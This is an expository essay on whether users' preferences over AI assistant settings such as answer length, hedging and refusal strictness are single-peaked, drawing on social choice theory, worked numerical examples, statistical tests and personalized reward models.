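# Whether people have single-peaked preferences over AI settings such as response length, hedging and refusal strictness

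## What is a single-peaked preference over an AI setting?

Suppose a woman who uses an AI assistant such as ChatGPT tries answers of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words and likes 200 best. She likes 100 less than 200, and 50 less than 100. She also likes 400 less than 200, and 800 less than 400. Her preference is single-peaked, which means that one level is best and, on each side of it, levels get worse with distance. The idea comes from voting theory, where the economist Duncan Black used it in 1948 to study committees. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of housemates who must agree on a thermostat setting. It also gives an example of a preference one would not expect, in which a politician likes an income tax rate of 20% best, then 70%, then 40%.

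A *setting* here is any scale along which someone can adjust an assistant's behaviour, such as how long its answers are, how much it hedges (adds caveats and expressions of doubt) or how readily it refuses a request. A *global setting* has a single value that applies to every topic and request. A person's *ideal point* is the level of a setting she likes best.

In symbols, write x ≻ y for "she likes level x better than level y", and p for her ideal point. Her preference is single-peaked if p ≻ x for every other level x and if, of any two levels on the same side of p, she likes the nearer one better:

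x ≻ y whenever y < x < p or p < x < y.

Elkind and colleagues prove that a strict ranking (one without ties) is single-peaked exactly when it has no three levels a < b < c with a ≻ b and c ≻ b, a condition that does not mention the ideal point. Such a triple is a valley, where the person likes the middle level less than both the lower and the higher one. A preference with a valley is called *two-peaked* here, even if it has three or more peaks. For example, a man might want either a short answer he can take in at a glance or a full treatment, and find 200 words too long for the first and too short for the second. If a strict ranking has a valley, it has one at three neighbouring levels, so with five lengths there are only three triples to check instead of ten.

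The definition is ordinal, so only the order of liking counts. The woman may be nearly indifferent between 200 and 400 words or may detest 400, and her preference can be single-peaked in either case. Her dislike need not grow evenly or be the same on both sides of the peak. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, points out that two people with the same ideal point must rank the levels on any one side of it in the same order, but may disagree when comparing levels on opposite sides. Even if we know that she likes 200 words best, we therefore do not know whether she prefers 100 or 400. Length can be measured in words or in doublings of words, since both put the levels in the same order.

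A single-peaked preference can have its peak at either end of the scale. *Single-Peaked Consistency for Weak Orders Is Easy* (2014) defines the property by splitting the scale at the favourite into a rising and a falling segment, one of which can be empty. Someone who always wants the longer answer, or who wants the assistant never to refuse, therefore has a single-peaked preference. This means that a person can have a single peak without wanting a moderate amount, and evidence that she prefers more of something at every step doesn't count against a single peak. A peak at the edge may also reflect the range on offer. A person whose favourite is 800 words on a scale that stops at 800 might have chosen 1,200 if the scale had gone further.

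Few people could tell a 190-word answer from a 210-word one, and many would call both ideal. Weymark calls a preference *single-plateaued* if a run of levels is equally good at the top and levels get steadily worse on either side of it. A single-peaked preference is the special case in which the run is one level long. When there are ties below the top, checking only neighbouring levels can miss a valley. For example, a person might like 50 words better than 100, be indifferent between 100 and 200, and like 400 better than 200. No three neighbouring levels form a valley here, but 50, 100 and 400 do.

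### Why the order of the levels has to come first

If the levels could be arranged after seeing the ranking, every strict ranking would count as single-peaked. A suitable order can be built by placing the favourite on a line, adding the second choice to its left or right, and then adding each later choice at either outer end. Each option after the first can go in two places, so a ranking of m options is single-peaked on 2^(m−1) different orders, as Elkind and colleagues show. For five options, that is 16 orders.

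Even the man with two peaks passes such a test. Suppose he ranks the lengths, from best to worst, as 50, 800, 100, 400 and 200 words. His ranking is single-peaked if the lengths are arranged in the order 800, 50, 100, 400, 200. But word count fixes the order of the lengths before he gives his preferences, and on that order his ranking has a valley at 200. The claim that preferences are single-peaked therefore has content for a setting, though it may have none for a menu whose items have no fixed order.

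The claim that a person's preferences are single-peaked rules out a larger share of possible rankings when the setting has more levels. With five levels in a fixed order, only 16 of the 120 possible rankings are single-peaked. With three levels, four of the six are, and the claim rules out only the two that put the middle level last. Someone who ranked three levels at random would therefore appear to have single-peaked preferences two times in three.

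Some products have three levels. OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes a verbosity parameter with the values low, medium and high. ChatGPT's controls are coarser. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes how users can move warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists towards "more" or "less", a choice that carries over to new chats. Adobe's *Customize AI responses* lists three options for its assistant's Style control besides an automatic default, namely Concise, Descriptive and Explanatory. Concise is presumably the shortest, but Adobe doesn't indicate which of the other two comes next. As long as that order is open, any one user's strict ranking of the three will pass the test for single-peakedness, because it will fit at least one of the two possible orders.

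Refusal settings must be ordered by something other than word count, which makes it useful to distinguish two kinds of global setting. A *uniform-level setting* gives every topic the same amount of something, such as 200 words or two caveats per answer. A *threshold setting* ranks requests by a score, such as estimated risk, and treats those above a cut-off differently, for example by refusing them.

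Google's *Safety settings*, documentation for developers who build on its Gemini models, describes something close to a threshold setting. A filter rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer chooses between Off, Block few, Block some and Block most. Each stricter choice blocks everything that the looser one would block, and possibly more, so the order of the choices is indisputable. The setting is not quite global, because the developer sets the threshold separately for harassment, hate speech, dangerous content and other categories. Google warns that the filter rates probability rather than severity, so a sentence about a robot punching someone may score higher than one about a robot slashing someone. Loosening the threshold therefore lets content through in an order that a person who cares about severity would not choose.

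Pure uniform-level settings, which produce the same amount for every kind of request, are harder to find. ChatGPT's option for fewer emojis, for example, allows a few in chatty replies and none in informational ones.

### One answer, or all the answers to come

The woman with the five lengths could have been comparing five answers to one question or choosing a length for everything she will ask next month. People who study AI feedback mostly collect judgments on answers to one prompt at a time, but choosing a global setting requires a judgment about all the answers a person will get.

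Let v(x, q) be the value she places on an answer at level x to a request of type q. With q fixed, v describes her preference over single answers. For a global setting, a natural measure is the average over her requests,

V(x) = Σ w(q) · v(x, q),

where w(q) is the share of her requests that are of type q. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure what a person gets from a deployed model in much this way: they take the expected utility over the queries it will meet, relative to choosing between two responses at random. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a different average, and one that belongs to a population instead of a person. It compares two policies (a policy being a model's way of responding to prompts) by how often a randomly drawn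 person prefers the first one's response to the second one's, averaged over prompts.

Even for one person, counting the requests on which each setting is better and adding up the values can favor different settings. Suppose that short answers are better by one unit on nine requests out of ten and that on the tenth a long answer is better by twenty. Short answers are better on more requests, but long answers have the higher total value, by eleven units. So V depends on how strongly she feels about each request, which the ordinal definition had let us ignore. Once we have V, whether it has one peak is again an ordinal question. But a single peak on every request does not guarantee a single peak in V, because a sum of single-peaked curves can have a valley. Differences between topics could therefore produce two peaks on a global setting. A study that finds an ideal length for answers to one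 prompt thus provides direct evidence about v but only indirect evidence about V.

### Many people, one assistant

A person who controls her own setting can adjust it until she is satisfied. Single-peaked preferences help her a little because, if her preferences are strict, any level she prefers to both its neighbours is her favourite overall, and she can stop there. Single-peakedness matters much more when a company picks one level for its whole staff or a developer picks the default for everyone. Halpern and colleagues observe that the usual way of training models on human feedback makes such choices implicitly, by treating conflicting judgments as noisy measurements of one shared standard.

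If one tries to choose openly, by majority vote, the first danger is a cycle. Let three people rank short, medium and long answers. The first ranks them short, medium, long; the second medium, long, short; the third long, short, medium. Two of the three prefer short to medium, two prefer medium to long, and two prefer long to short, so whichever length the group picks, a majority wants to replace it. The third person is the culprit, in the sense that she alone puts the middle level last. When everyone is single-peaked on the same scale, strict majority preferences cannot go round in a circle, as Elkind and colleagues prove. (Average ratings are less well behaved. If half of a group loves level 2 and cares for little else, and the other half feels the same about level 8, each person has one peak while the curve of average ratings has two.)

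The second danger is that people misreport their preferences. As Elkind and colleagues recall, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more options and no restriction on preferences, every voting rule under which each option can win is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. This result doesn't hold when preferences are single-peaked. Under the *median rule*, each person reports an ideal point and the middle report wins. Suppose five people's ideal points for refusal strictness, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The median and the mean are both 5. If the person at 9 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.2, which she prefers to 5, but the median stays the same. If only the person at 6 misreports, she can gain more under the mean, since reporting 10 would raise it to 5.8, almost exactly what she wants.

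These tricks fail when the median is used. Someone whose ideal point is above the median can move it only by reporting a level below it, which lowers the median further from her ideal point, to a level she likes less. Someone below the median can likewise only push it further away, and the person at the median already has her favourite level.

The step "and so to a level she likes less" assumes single-peaked preferences. If the preferences of the person at 9 had two peaks and she preferred 3 to 5, she could gain by reporting 0, which would lower the median to 3.

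Weymark credits Black with showing that, for an odd number of people, majority voting selects the median ideal point and nobody can manipulate the result. In the example, 5 beats 6 by three votes to two, because the people at 2, 3 and 5 prefer it, and it beats 3 by the same margin. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, asked which other rules nobody can manipulate when people report only their ideal points. If the rule must also treat everyone alike and never pick a level when everybody prefers some other one, these rules are exactly the ones that add fixed ballots, one fewer than there are people, and take the median of all the ballots. With five people there are four fixed ballots. Putting two at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. An operator who wants a more cautious default could put three at 10 and one at 0. The median of all nine ballots is then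 6, and still nobody gains by misreporting.

The median rule ignores how strongly people feel. The person at 9 might find level 5 nearly useless while the other four would hardly notice a move to 6, but the median would still be 5. The rule also works on only one scale at a time. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's result does not carry over to choices that differ in more than one dimension, so an operator who sets length, hedging and strictness together needs a further assumption about how the three interact.

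## Why would a preference over length or caution have one peak?

Many researchers build on single-peaked preferences, but few have studied why preferences have this shape, as Koornstra (2007) notes in *Changing Choices*. The main explanation comes from *Single-peaked functions and the theory of preference*, a 1977 paper by Clyde Coombs and George Avrunin. In *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of his former teacher, Tversky (1992) recalls that Coombs refused to take the single peak as given. Coombs thought that every nontrivial choice involves weighing a benefit against a drawback, and that "good things satiate" while "bad things escalate".

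Koornstra retells Coombs and Avrunin's example of the length of a vacation. Each extra week adds less pleasure than the one before. Meanwhile the bills rise, and being away from home, friends and business, which hardly matters at first, matters more and more. Eventually another week is no longer worth it, and each week after that is worth even less.

An answer from an AI assistant plausibly works the same way. The first hundred words usually carry the main point, and later ones add detail but take up more of the reader's time. With hedging, the first caveat may identify the one thing she should check, while the sixth may only make that caveat harder to notice.

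### Deriving the peak

For one person and one request, let B(x) be the benefit she gets from an answer of x words and C(x) the burden of reading it, in the same units, so the answer's net value to her is v(x) = B(x) − C(x). Suppose that B is concave, so each further word adds less benefit than the one before, and that C is convex, so each further word adds at least as much burden as the one before. The net gain from each further word then shrinks, and if it turns negative, the losses grow with each word after that, so v cannot rise again once it has started to fall.

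The same conclusion follows from the test for a valley. Take three lengths a < b < c and write the middle one as a weighted average of the others, b = λa + (1 − λ)c, with λ between 0 and 1. Because v is concave,

v(b) ≥ λ·v(a) + (1 − λ)·v(c) ≥ min(v(a), v(c)).

Of any three lengths, the middle one is therefore never worse than both of the others. If the benefit B is strictly concave or the reading effort C is strictly convex, there is one best length rather than a range of equally good ones. So there is still a single peak when every word takes the same effort to read, as long as each added word brings less benefit than the one before.

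Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that x words give a reader a benefit of 10 ln(1 + x/50) and that reading subtracts 0.02 per word. The next word adds 10/(50 + x), which falls to 0.02 at x = 450, so her ideal point is 450 words. If she is in a hurry and each word subtracts 0.04, her ideal point drops to 200. If each word subtracts c, her ideal point is 10/c − 50 for c below 0.2, and at 0.2 or more she wants no answer at all. As c approaches zero, her ideal point grows without limit, so on a real scale, which has a maximum length, her peak would be at the maximum.

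| Words | Value to the unhurried reader | Value to the hurried reader |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| 400 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 800 | 12.3 | −3.7 |

The unhurried reader's curve is rather flat around its peak. Any length between 300 and 600 words scores within 0.6 units of her maximum. So even if the theory is right about her, her peak can be hard to find in noisy ratings.

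A curve can also have a single peak without being concave. If we measure length in doublings instead of words, the unhurried reader's curve is no longer concave because it bends upwards below about 108 words, but it still rises to 450 words and then falls. So an upward bend in someone's ratings isn't a sign of a second peak.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that people's choices fit a concave curve with an ideal point. In *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, Seror (2026) asked 469 French respondents two questions about policy priorities, first freely and then under 19 constraints that forced them to trade one answer off against the other. For the average respondent, 82% of the constrained answers were jointly compatible with one ideal point and with conditions that any concave, single-peaked utility must meet. Seror tested individuals rather than averages, as this question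 requires, but opinions on policy are quite different from preferences about answer length.

For refusals on a single topic, the argument for a single peak does not need to assume satiation as a psychological principle. A setting might rank questions about medication by estimated risk and refuse those above a cut-off. As a user tightens the cut-off, each additional refusal blocks a milder question than the last, so it prevents less harm, and the blocked answer is probably at least as useful. The ranking itself therefore makes the net gain per refusal shrink. This works only if the score ranks questions by what the user cares about. With a filter like Google's, which ignores severity, the gain per refusal can rise as well as fall.

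### If the reader gets used to the cost

Bad things do not always escalate, since people get used to noise and a reader may get used to long answers. According to Koornstra, Coombs and Avrunin saw this and replied that a single peak is still guaranteed if people adapt to the bad more slowly than they satiate on the good. This is because v rises as long as the next word adds more good than bad, and if the ratio of added good to added bad falls steadily, it can pass 1 only once.

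For example, suppose the benefit of an x-word answer is 10(1 − e^(−x/100)) and the burden of reading it is 12(1 − e^(−x/400)), again with made-up numbers. Both curves level off, the benefit sooner, and v, the benefit minus the burden, has a single peak at about 160 words. Swapping the two curves describes a reader who finds it hard to get into an answer but, once absorbed, barely notices the extra words and goes on learning from them. The peak at 160 words becomes a valley, where v is −4.0. Getting no answer is worth 0 to her and a 1,600-word answer is worth 1.8, so she prefers either to a 160-word answer.

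The argument depends on whether reward or aversion fades first, and Koornstra objects that Coombs and Avrunin have no evidence on this. He points to athletes who train far past the normal limits of fatigue and pain, and to people who endured torture or concentration camps. He also cites nine studies, collected by the psychologist Berlyne, in which aversion began at higher intensities than reward, whereas Coombs and Avrunin start both curves at the same point.

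I don't think either objection does much damage in the case of reading.

A downside that starts late and then grows steadily is convex, which supports a single peak. Torture is also a poor guide to whether the thousandth word of an answer irritates more than the hundredth. Koornstra derives a single-peaked curve from other premises, so he disputes only the reason for the peak.

According to the 1977 abstract, which Avrunin reproduces in *Publications of George Avrunin*, a single peak is inevitable with one component, quite likely with two, and "must be contrived" with three or more. For answer length, having more components does not by itself prevent a single peak, because word count fixes the order of the levels and any sum of concave curves is concave. But each extra component may have a curve that isn't concave, which can create a second peak. Suppose the unhurried reader also gains 8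 units from any answer she can read without scrolling, and only the 50-word answer is short enough among the five lengths. Her values become 13.9, 9.0, 12.1, 14.0 and 12.3, with a valley at 100 words, because the extra benefit vanishes all at once between 50 and 100 words instead of satiating gradually.

### Half-measures

Some answers are useful only when complete. If the instructions for resetting a router take 300 words, the first 200 are useless without the rest. Suppose the full instructions are worth 10 and the effort of reading subtracts 0.02 per word. Then no answer is worth 0, 100 words −2, 200 words −4 and 300 words 4, and the value falls again beyond 300. The person prefers the full answer to none, but prefers none to a partial one, so the preference has two peaks, at 0 and 300 words. The derivation fails here because its first premise is that the benefit comes early and then tails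 off, whereas in this case it all comes at the end.

A middle level of caution can also be worse than either extreme. Suppose a user asks about combining two medicines, and the assistant can answer fully, answer vaguely or decline. A vague answer may take her a minute to read before she realises that it doesn't help. She would then rank the full answer first, the refusal second and the vague answer last, so her preference would have a valley at the middle level. Whether people like partial answers to risky requests less than refusals is an empirical question. For a single request, the problem can arise only if the setting's middle levels dilute the answer, not if the setting just determines whether the assistant answers or refuses.

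### Leaving for another tool

So far the person has had to take whatever the assistant gives her. Economists have studied what happens when people can go elsewhere, as with public schools. *Support for public provision of a private good with top-up and opt-out* (Buckley, Cuff and colleagues, 2015) credits *The demand for education in public and private school systems* (Stiglitz, 1974) with the result that if households can opt out of a public service, their preferences over spending on it are no longer single-peaked. *Ends against the middle* (Epple and Romano, 1996) also traces the failure to the private alternative. A household may prefer either high or low public spending to a level in between. With high spending it would use good public schools, and with low spending it would pay little tax and go private. With middling spending it would pay a substantial tax for schools it finds mediocre.

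A small calculation shows the valley. In Buckley and colleagues' model, a household's utility depends on a power of its consumption and a power of its school spending. Here utility is the sum of the two square roots, and the household earns 150 where the mean income is 100. A tax at rate t then pays for schools worth 100t per pupil (ignoring the money that departing pupils leave behind). With no tax, the household chooses a private school, splits its income evenly between schooling and consumption, and gets a utility of 2√75, or 17.3. At a tax of 20% it still chooses a private school, by a small margin, and gets 15.5. At 40% it uses the public school and gets 15.8, and at 80% it gets 14.4. So it likes a 20% tax less than either no tax or a 40% tax.

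Such preferences change who votes with whom. In the model in *On The Political Economy Of Educational Vouchers* (Epple and Romano, 2012), the poorest households and the rich households that use private schools both want lower spending, while a middle-income group wants more. *Opting out of publicly provided services* (Glomm and Ravikumar, 1998) gives conditions under which some tax rate still wins a majority vote.

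Real people may also be less ready to defect than the theory assumes. Buckley and colleagues gave laboratory subjects different incomes and asked each to name a preferred tax rate, with the median becoming the actual rate. They framed the decision neutrally as a choice between investment funds. When subjects could opt out, the chosen rate was significantly higher than predicted, and those with higher incomes supported the public fund although it did not pay them to. Each subject named only a favourite rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone's preferences had more than one peak.

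An AI user's outside option might be a search engine or a rival assistant. Suppose it is worth a fixed amount u to her, whatever the setting of the assistant she leaves. She stays when v(x) is higher than u and leaves when it is lower, so each level is worth

max(v(x), u).

If u is 6.5, the hurried reader's values for the five lengths become 6.5, 7.0, 8.1, 6.5 and 6.5. She is now indifferent between 400 and 800 words because she would use neither answer, so her curve is flat there. Strictly speaking, such ties violate the definition of a single-peaked preference, but they don't create a valley, because raising all the low values to a common floor cannot push a middle level below both its neighbours.

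A second peak requires leaving to become more attractive as the setting moves further from a person's ideal point. The school tax has this effect because a household that switches to private school is better off when the tax is lower. A user who pays for every word, wanted or not, is in a similar position, since leaving costs her less when the unwanted answers are short. With a flat subscription, the length of the answers doesn't affect what leaving costs her.

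Wasted time can make a vague answer worse than a refusal. Suppose the full answer about the two medicines is worth 10 to her, the other tool is worth 6, and the time she spends reading a vague answer before giving up on it takes away 2. She gets 6 from a refusal, because she switches to the other tool at once, but only 4 from a vague answer, because she switches late. If she could spot the vagueness immediately, she would get 6 either way, and her preference curve would be flat there instead of dipping at the vague answer.

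Staying and asking for more has a milder effect than leaving. Buckley and colleagues report that preferences remain single-peaked when households can top up the public service with private purchases instead of giving it up. Readers can similarly top up an assistant's short answer by asking a follow-up question. If a reader can bring any short answer to her ideal length with a fixed amount of effort, then no short answer is worth less to her than the ideal one minus that effort. Her preference curve is therefore flat across very short answers but still has one peak. The value of overlong answers has no such floor unless she can have them shortened as easily.

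## How can data show whether a person has an ideal point?

In theory, one person's liking for a response could rise up to 200 words and then fall, while another person could prefer either a very short or a very long response to one in between. To find out which pattern a person has, a researcher can ask them to rank several levels of a setting and check whether any level ranks below both a lower and a higher one. If the person has a single peak, no level will.

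Passing this test means more when there are more levels, because a smaller share of the possible rankings pass. Lackner and Lackner (2015) count the passing rankings in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, starting with the level a person likes least. That level must lie at one end of the scale, because otherwise the person would prefer the levels on both sides of it. The next worst must then lie at one end of the remaining levels, and so on. Each step offers two choices until only the favourite is left, so with k levels, 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings pass.

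| Levels | Possible rankings | Single-peaked rankings | Chance that a random ranking passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 4.4% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 1.3% |

Having a person rank the settings of a low, medium and high control once is therefore a very weak test. The test is more useful if she ranks them separately for several requests. Someone who answers at random has a 13% chance of passing on all five of five requests, about the same as with a single ranking of five levels.

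A single-peaked ranking can peak at either end of the scale, so testing whether people have a moderate ideal also requires checking where the peak is. Of the 16 possible single-peaked rankings of five response lengths, 14 peak at one of the three middle lengths.

### What averages hide

Researchers often pool many people's ratings, and the pooled curve can have a different shape from every individual curve in it. Suppose Ann always prefers the shorter of two answers and Ben always prefers the longer. The table gives two versions of their ratings.

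| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, if medium is nearly as good as short | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben, if medium is nearly as good as long | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Ann, if medium is nearly useless | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, if medium is nearly useless | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Each person's ranking is the same in both versions and has a single peak. But the first average peaks at medium, which is neither person's favourite, and the second has a valley that neither person's preferences have.

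Averaging people's ratings can also hide second peaks. If one person rates five levels 4, 1, 8, 7 and 2, and another rates them 2, 7, 8, 1 and 4, each has two peaks, but their average, 3, 4, 8, 4 and 3, has only one. If each participant rates only one level, researchers can't check for this because the data contain no individual curves.

### Slopes, curves and two lines

An analyst can miss the peak even in one person's ratings by fitting a straight line to them. The unhurried reader from the previous section has an ideal point of 450 words and likes 800 words less than 400. The hurried reader has an ideal point of 200 words and likes 50 words less than 200. A line through the unhurried reader's five values rises by 1.8 units per doubling of length, and a line through the hurried reader's values falls by 1.8. An analyst who saw only these lines would wrongly conclude that the unhurried reader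 likes long answers and the hurried reader likes short ones.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, contains a real case. It sorts each model's responses into fifths by length. When the models got all the evidence in one turn, accuracy from the shortest fifth to the longest was 55.8%, 57.7%, 58.9%, 54.4% and 40.8%. When the same evidence came over several turns, accuracy fell all the way, from 49.3% to 41.0%. A straight line falls by 3.3 points per fifth through the first series and by only 2.0 through the second, so the slope makes the series with a peak look like the better argument for brevity. (These figures measure accuracy rather than anyone's liking, and the rise before the peak is just three points.)

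The usual remedy is to add a squared term to the regression, which turns the line into a parabola, and to claim a peak if the term is significant. But this test can find a peak where there is none. A parabola can't level off and stay level, so if liking climbs steeply and then flattens, the best-fitting parabola may turn down at the far end even though liking doesn't fall. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn points out in *Two Lines* (2018) that in some scenarios the method finds a U-shape 100% of the time when the true curve is logarithmic and never turns.

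Simonsohn's alternative, in *Two-lines* (2017), is to fit one line to the low values and another to the high ones, and to claim a peak only if the first rises, the second falls and both slopes are statistically significant. The lines need not meet, because each estimates an average slope over its own range. The hard part is deciding where to split the data. His procedure moves the split to give the weaker line more statistical power at the expense of the stronger one. After a reader found a case where differences in noise between the two ranges produced about 20% false positives, he also recommended standard errors that allow for such differences.

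The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, re-examined a study in which 188 workers rated their own use of AI from 1 to 7 and their supervisors rated their creativity. A quadratic regression had estimated that creativity peaked at a use score of 4.5. But 38% of the workers scored below 2 and fewer than 10% scored 6 or more, and a steep rise in creativity among light users made the fitted curve turn down among heavy users. The downturn disappeared when Simonsohn excluded the light users, and the two-lines test found no significant inverted U (p = .81).

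The two-lines test would still find a peak in Ann and Ben's pooled ratings in the first version, so the analyst has to run it on each person separately. It also checks for something slightly different from the valley test. A rise followed by a fall is evidence of an ideal point inside the range, though either line could miss a small dip. If only a rise is significant, the person's peak may be at the top of the range. A significant fall followed by a significant rise is evidence of a valley.

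### When a setting changes more than one thing

Long answers differ from short ones in more than length. *Composition, Not Conversation* attributes the extra words in its several-turn condition to hedging, so sorting those answers by length would also partly sort them by hedging. The annotation guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgments on AI responses, give a very long answer the top verbosity score whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". A reader could therefore dislike a repetitive answer and like a detailed one even though both have the same verbosity score.

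Bundling length with another feature, such as headings, can create a valley in the ratings. Suppose a reader would rate responses of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but takes off 2.5 points for headings, which the model uses from 200 words upwards. Her ratings become 1, 2, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with a valley at 200. If the product's length control always brings headings with it, she does have a two-peaked preference over that control. But the valley is an error if the question is about length itself, and the headings need to be removed to answer it.

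### Methods for one person

The most direct method is to show a person two levels at a time and ask which she prefers. If there are five response lengths, comparing each with the next longest takes four questions. Her answers are not single-peaked if she prefers the shorter of one pair but the longer of a pair further up the scale. Someone who answers at random would pass this test 31% of the time. If the test covers all ten possible pairs, random answers would produce a single-peaked ranking only 1.6% of the time.

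People's mistakes can also look like valleys. Suppose a reader picks the level she really prefers 80% of the time, and her errors are independent. If she compares her favourite once with each of its two neighbours, she has a 4% chance of getting both wrong and appearing to have a valley at her ideal point. If she makes each comparison five times and the majority counts, that chance drops to 0.3%. Near a flat peak, where she might pick correctly only 60% of the time, five repetitions reduce the chance only from 16% to 10%.

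Coombs's method, *unfolding*, assumes that people choose whichever option is nearer to their ideal point. This is a stronger assumption than single-peakedness, so we can learn more from the same choices. A person's ranking is then the scale folded at the ideal point, and unfolding works backwards from the ranking to work out where that point lies. If a reader prefers 400 words to 200, her ideal point must be above the midpoint, 300. With distance measured in words, the assumption allows only 11 rankings of our five lengths, compared with 16 for single-peakedness alone.

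The extra assumption is that she likes two settings equally if they are the same distance above and below her ideal point, so the result depends on the unit of measurement. The unhurried reader likes 400 words best, then 800, then 200. If length is measured in words, her preference for 800 over 200 puts her ideal point above 500, although it is 450. If length is measured in doublings, the same ranking puts it between 400 and 566, which is correct. A poor fit in unfolding may therefore come from the wrong unit, or from a preference that falls faster on one side of the peak, rather than from a second peak.

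Food researchers often ask people directly how far a product is from their ideal. On a *just-about-right scale*, a taster might mark a drink as not sweet enough, just about right or too sweet. The question assumes that the taster has an ideal point, but the answers can still provide evidence against one. As answers get longer, a reader with one ideal length should move from "too short" through "about right" to "too long" without going back. A reader with two ideal lengths might call 100 words too long, because he wanted a quick answer, and 400 words too short, because he wanted a full treatment. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has a similar-looking five-point scale from succinct to verbose, but raters use it to judge an answer's length against what the prompt asks for, not to say whether they would have liked it shorter.

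Seror surveyed French respondents and inferred their ideal points from forced compromises. In each round the interface links two sliders, so a respondent can't set both answers freely. If her two answers have to add up to 6 and she chooses 4 and 2, her ideal pair can't have a higher first answer and a lower second one, because she could have moved closer to it on both questions by sliding further. For the same reason, it can't have a lower first answer and a higher second one. So her ideal answers are either both at least as high as her choices or both no higher. In other rounds the two answers rise together, which rules out different regions. After 19 rounds, the ideal points compatible with the largest number of choices covered less than 1% of the answer space for the median respondent.

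Seror also proves when such choices are consistent with a concave utility function that has an ideal point. This alone cannot test for an ideal point, because a person who is indifferent between all answers could make any choices. He adds the condition that utility must increase towards the ideal point at every choice. Every concave, single-peaked utility function meets this condition, but so do some that are not single-peaked.

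The average score of 82% is hard to interpret. Seror found that simulated random answers never reached 100%, but the average respondent didn't either. Comparing 82% with the average score of random answers would be more useful. Seror also cautions that a low score may reflect confusion or lack of effort. For 35% of respondents, the best-fitting ideal points lay in separate regions, but each region is a possible location for a single peak, so this isn't evidence of two peaks.

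A version for AI could link a length slider to a caveat slider and show the user the resulting answers. If her choices failed the test, she might have two peaks, or she might want more or fewer caveats depending on the length of the answer. Seror's condition can also fail in the second case.

### Reward models with an ideal point

Developers train assistants with *reward models*, which predict which of two responses people will prefer. The standard kind learns one score for everybody. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, instead give each user an ideal point, an idea that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects to a long tradition in political science and psychometrics. In the basic version, user i prefers response l to response r with probability

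P(l ≻ r) = h(d(r, aᵢ)² − d(l, aᵢ)²),

where aᵢ is her ideal point, d is distance and h is an increasing function that equals ½ at zero. The nearer response is more likely to win, and the choice is noisiest when both are equally far away. To get by with few comparisons per user, PAL treats each ideal point as a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share.

If two responses differ only in their length t, a response's score in the simplest case is

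−m(t − aᵢ)² = −mt² + 2maᵢt − maᵢ²,

with m > 0. This is a parabola with its peak at aᵢ. The squared term is the same for everybody, and people differ only in the linear term. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, the later conference version, derive the same split for responses with many features. A linear model leaves the squared term out, so everyone's favourite length is at one end of the scale.

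The two models can therefore make different predictions about the same person. If she prefers 400 words to 200, the linear model predicts that she will also prefer 800 to 400, while under the ideal-point model she may prefer 400 to 800. A researcher could fit both models to some of her comparisons and see which predicts the rest better. The researcher should also fit a third model, with a free value for every level. PAL does not let m be negative, so the simple parabola could not fit a valley in the data, even a clear one.

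PAL as built tests this poorly. It measures distance in a space that a neural network learns, and the network's mapping from answers to that space can be nonlinear. As answers get longer, they might approach the ideal point, move away and approach it again. A single peak over length is guaranteed only if the mapping is linear and longer answers lie along a straight line.

Comparing PAL's two versions doesn't help much either, because both have an ideal point. PAL-A scores responses by their distance from it. PAL-B uses an inner product, but it places all responses on a sphere, where a larger inner product means a smaller distance. PAL-B also lets the ideal point change with the prompt. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, PAL-A predicted 69.3% of choices and PAL-B 71.1%. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025)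 re-implements PAL with a dot product between the response and the user's "ideal point". Unless this version also confines responses to a sphere, its "ideal point" is only a direction, because a response further out in that direction always scores higher.

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment on length, using summaries of Reddit posts. After ten examples from each new user, their model, PAL-B, predicted these users' choices with 92% accuracy. But length alone determines the choices in this dataset. A majority prefer the longer summary and a minority prefer the shorter, so the data contain no one with an ideal length in the middle for PAL-B to detect.

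### What a direct test needs

Some recent work studies response length without asking people for their own ideal. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) collects prompts that a short answer can satisfy and measures how far a model's response exceeds a minimal sufficient answer, so the benchmark fixes the ideal length in advance. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) acknowledges as a limitation that the ideal length "varies significantly among individuals".

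A direct test would have the same person judge answers to the same request at five or more levels of the setting, over a range wide enough that her favourite is unlikely to lie outside it. The researcher would fix the order of the levels beforehand, hide the labels and let her report no preference, since many people will have several adjacent levels tied for favourite.

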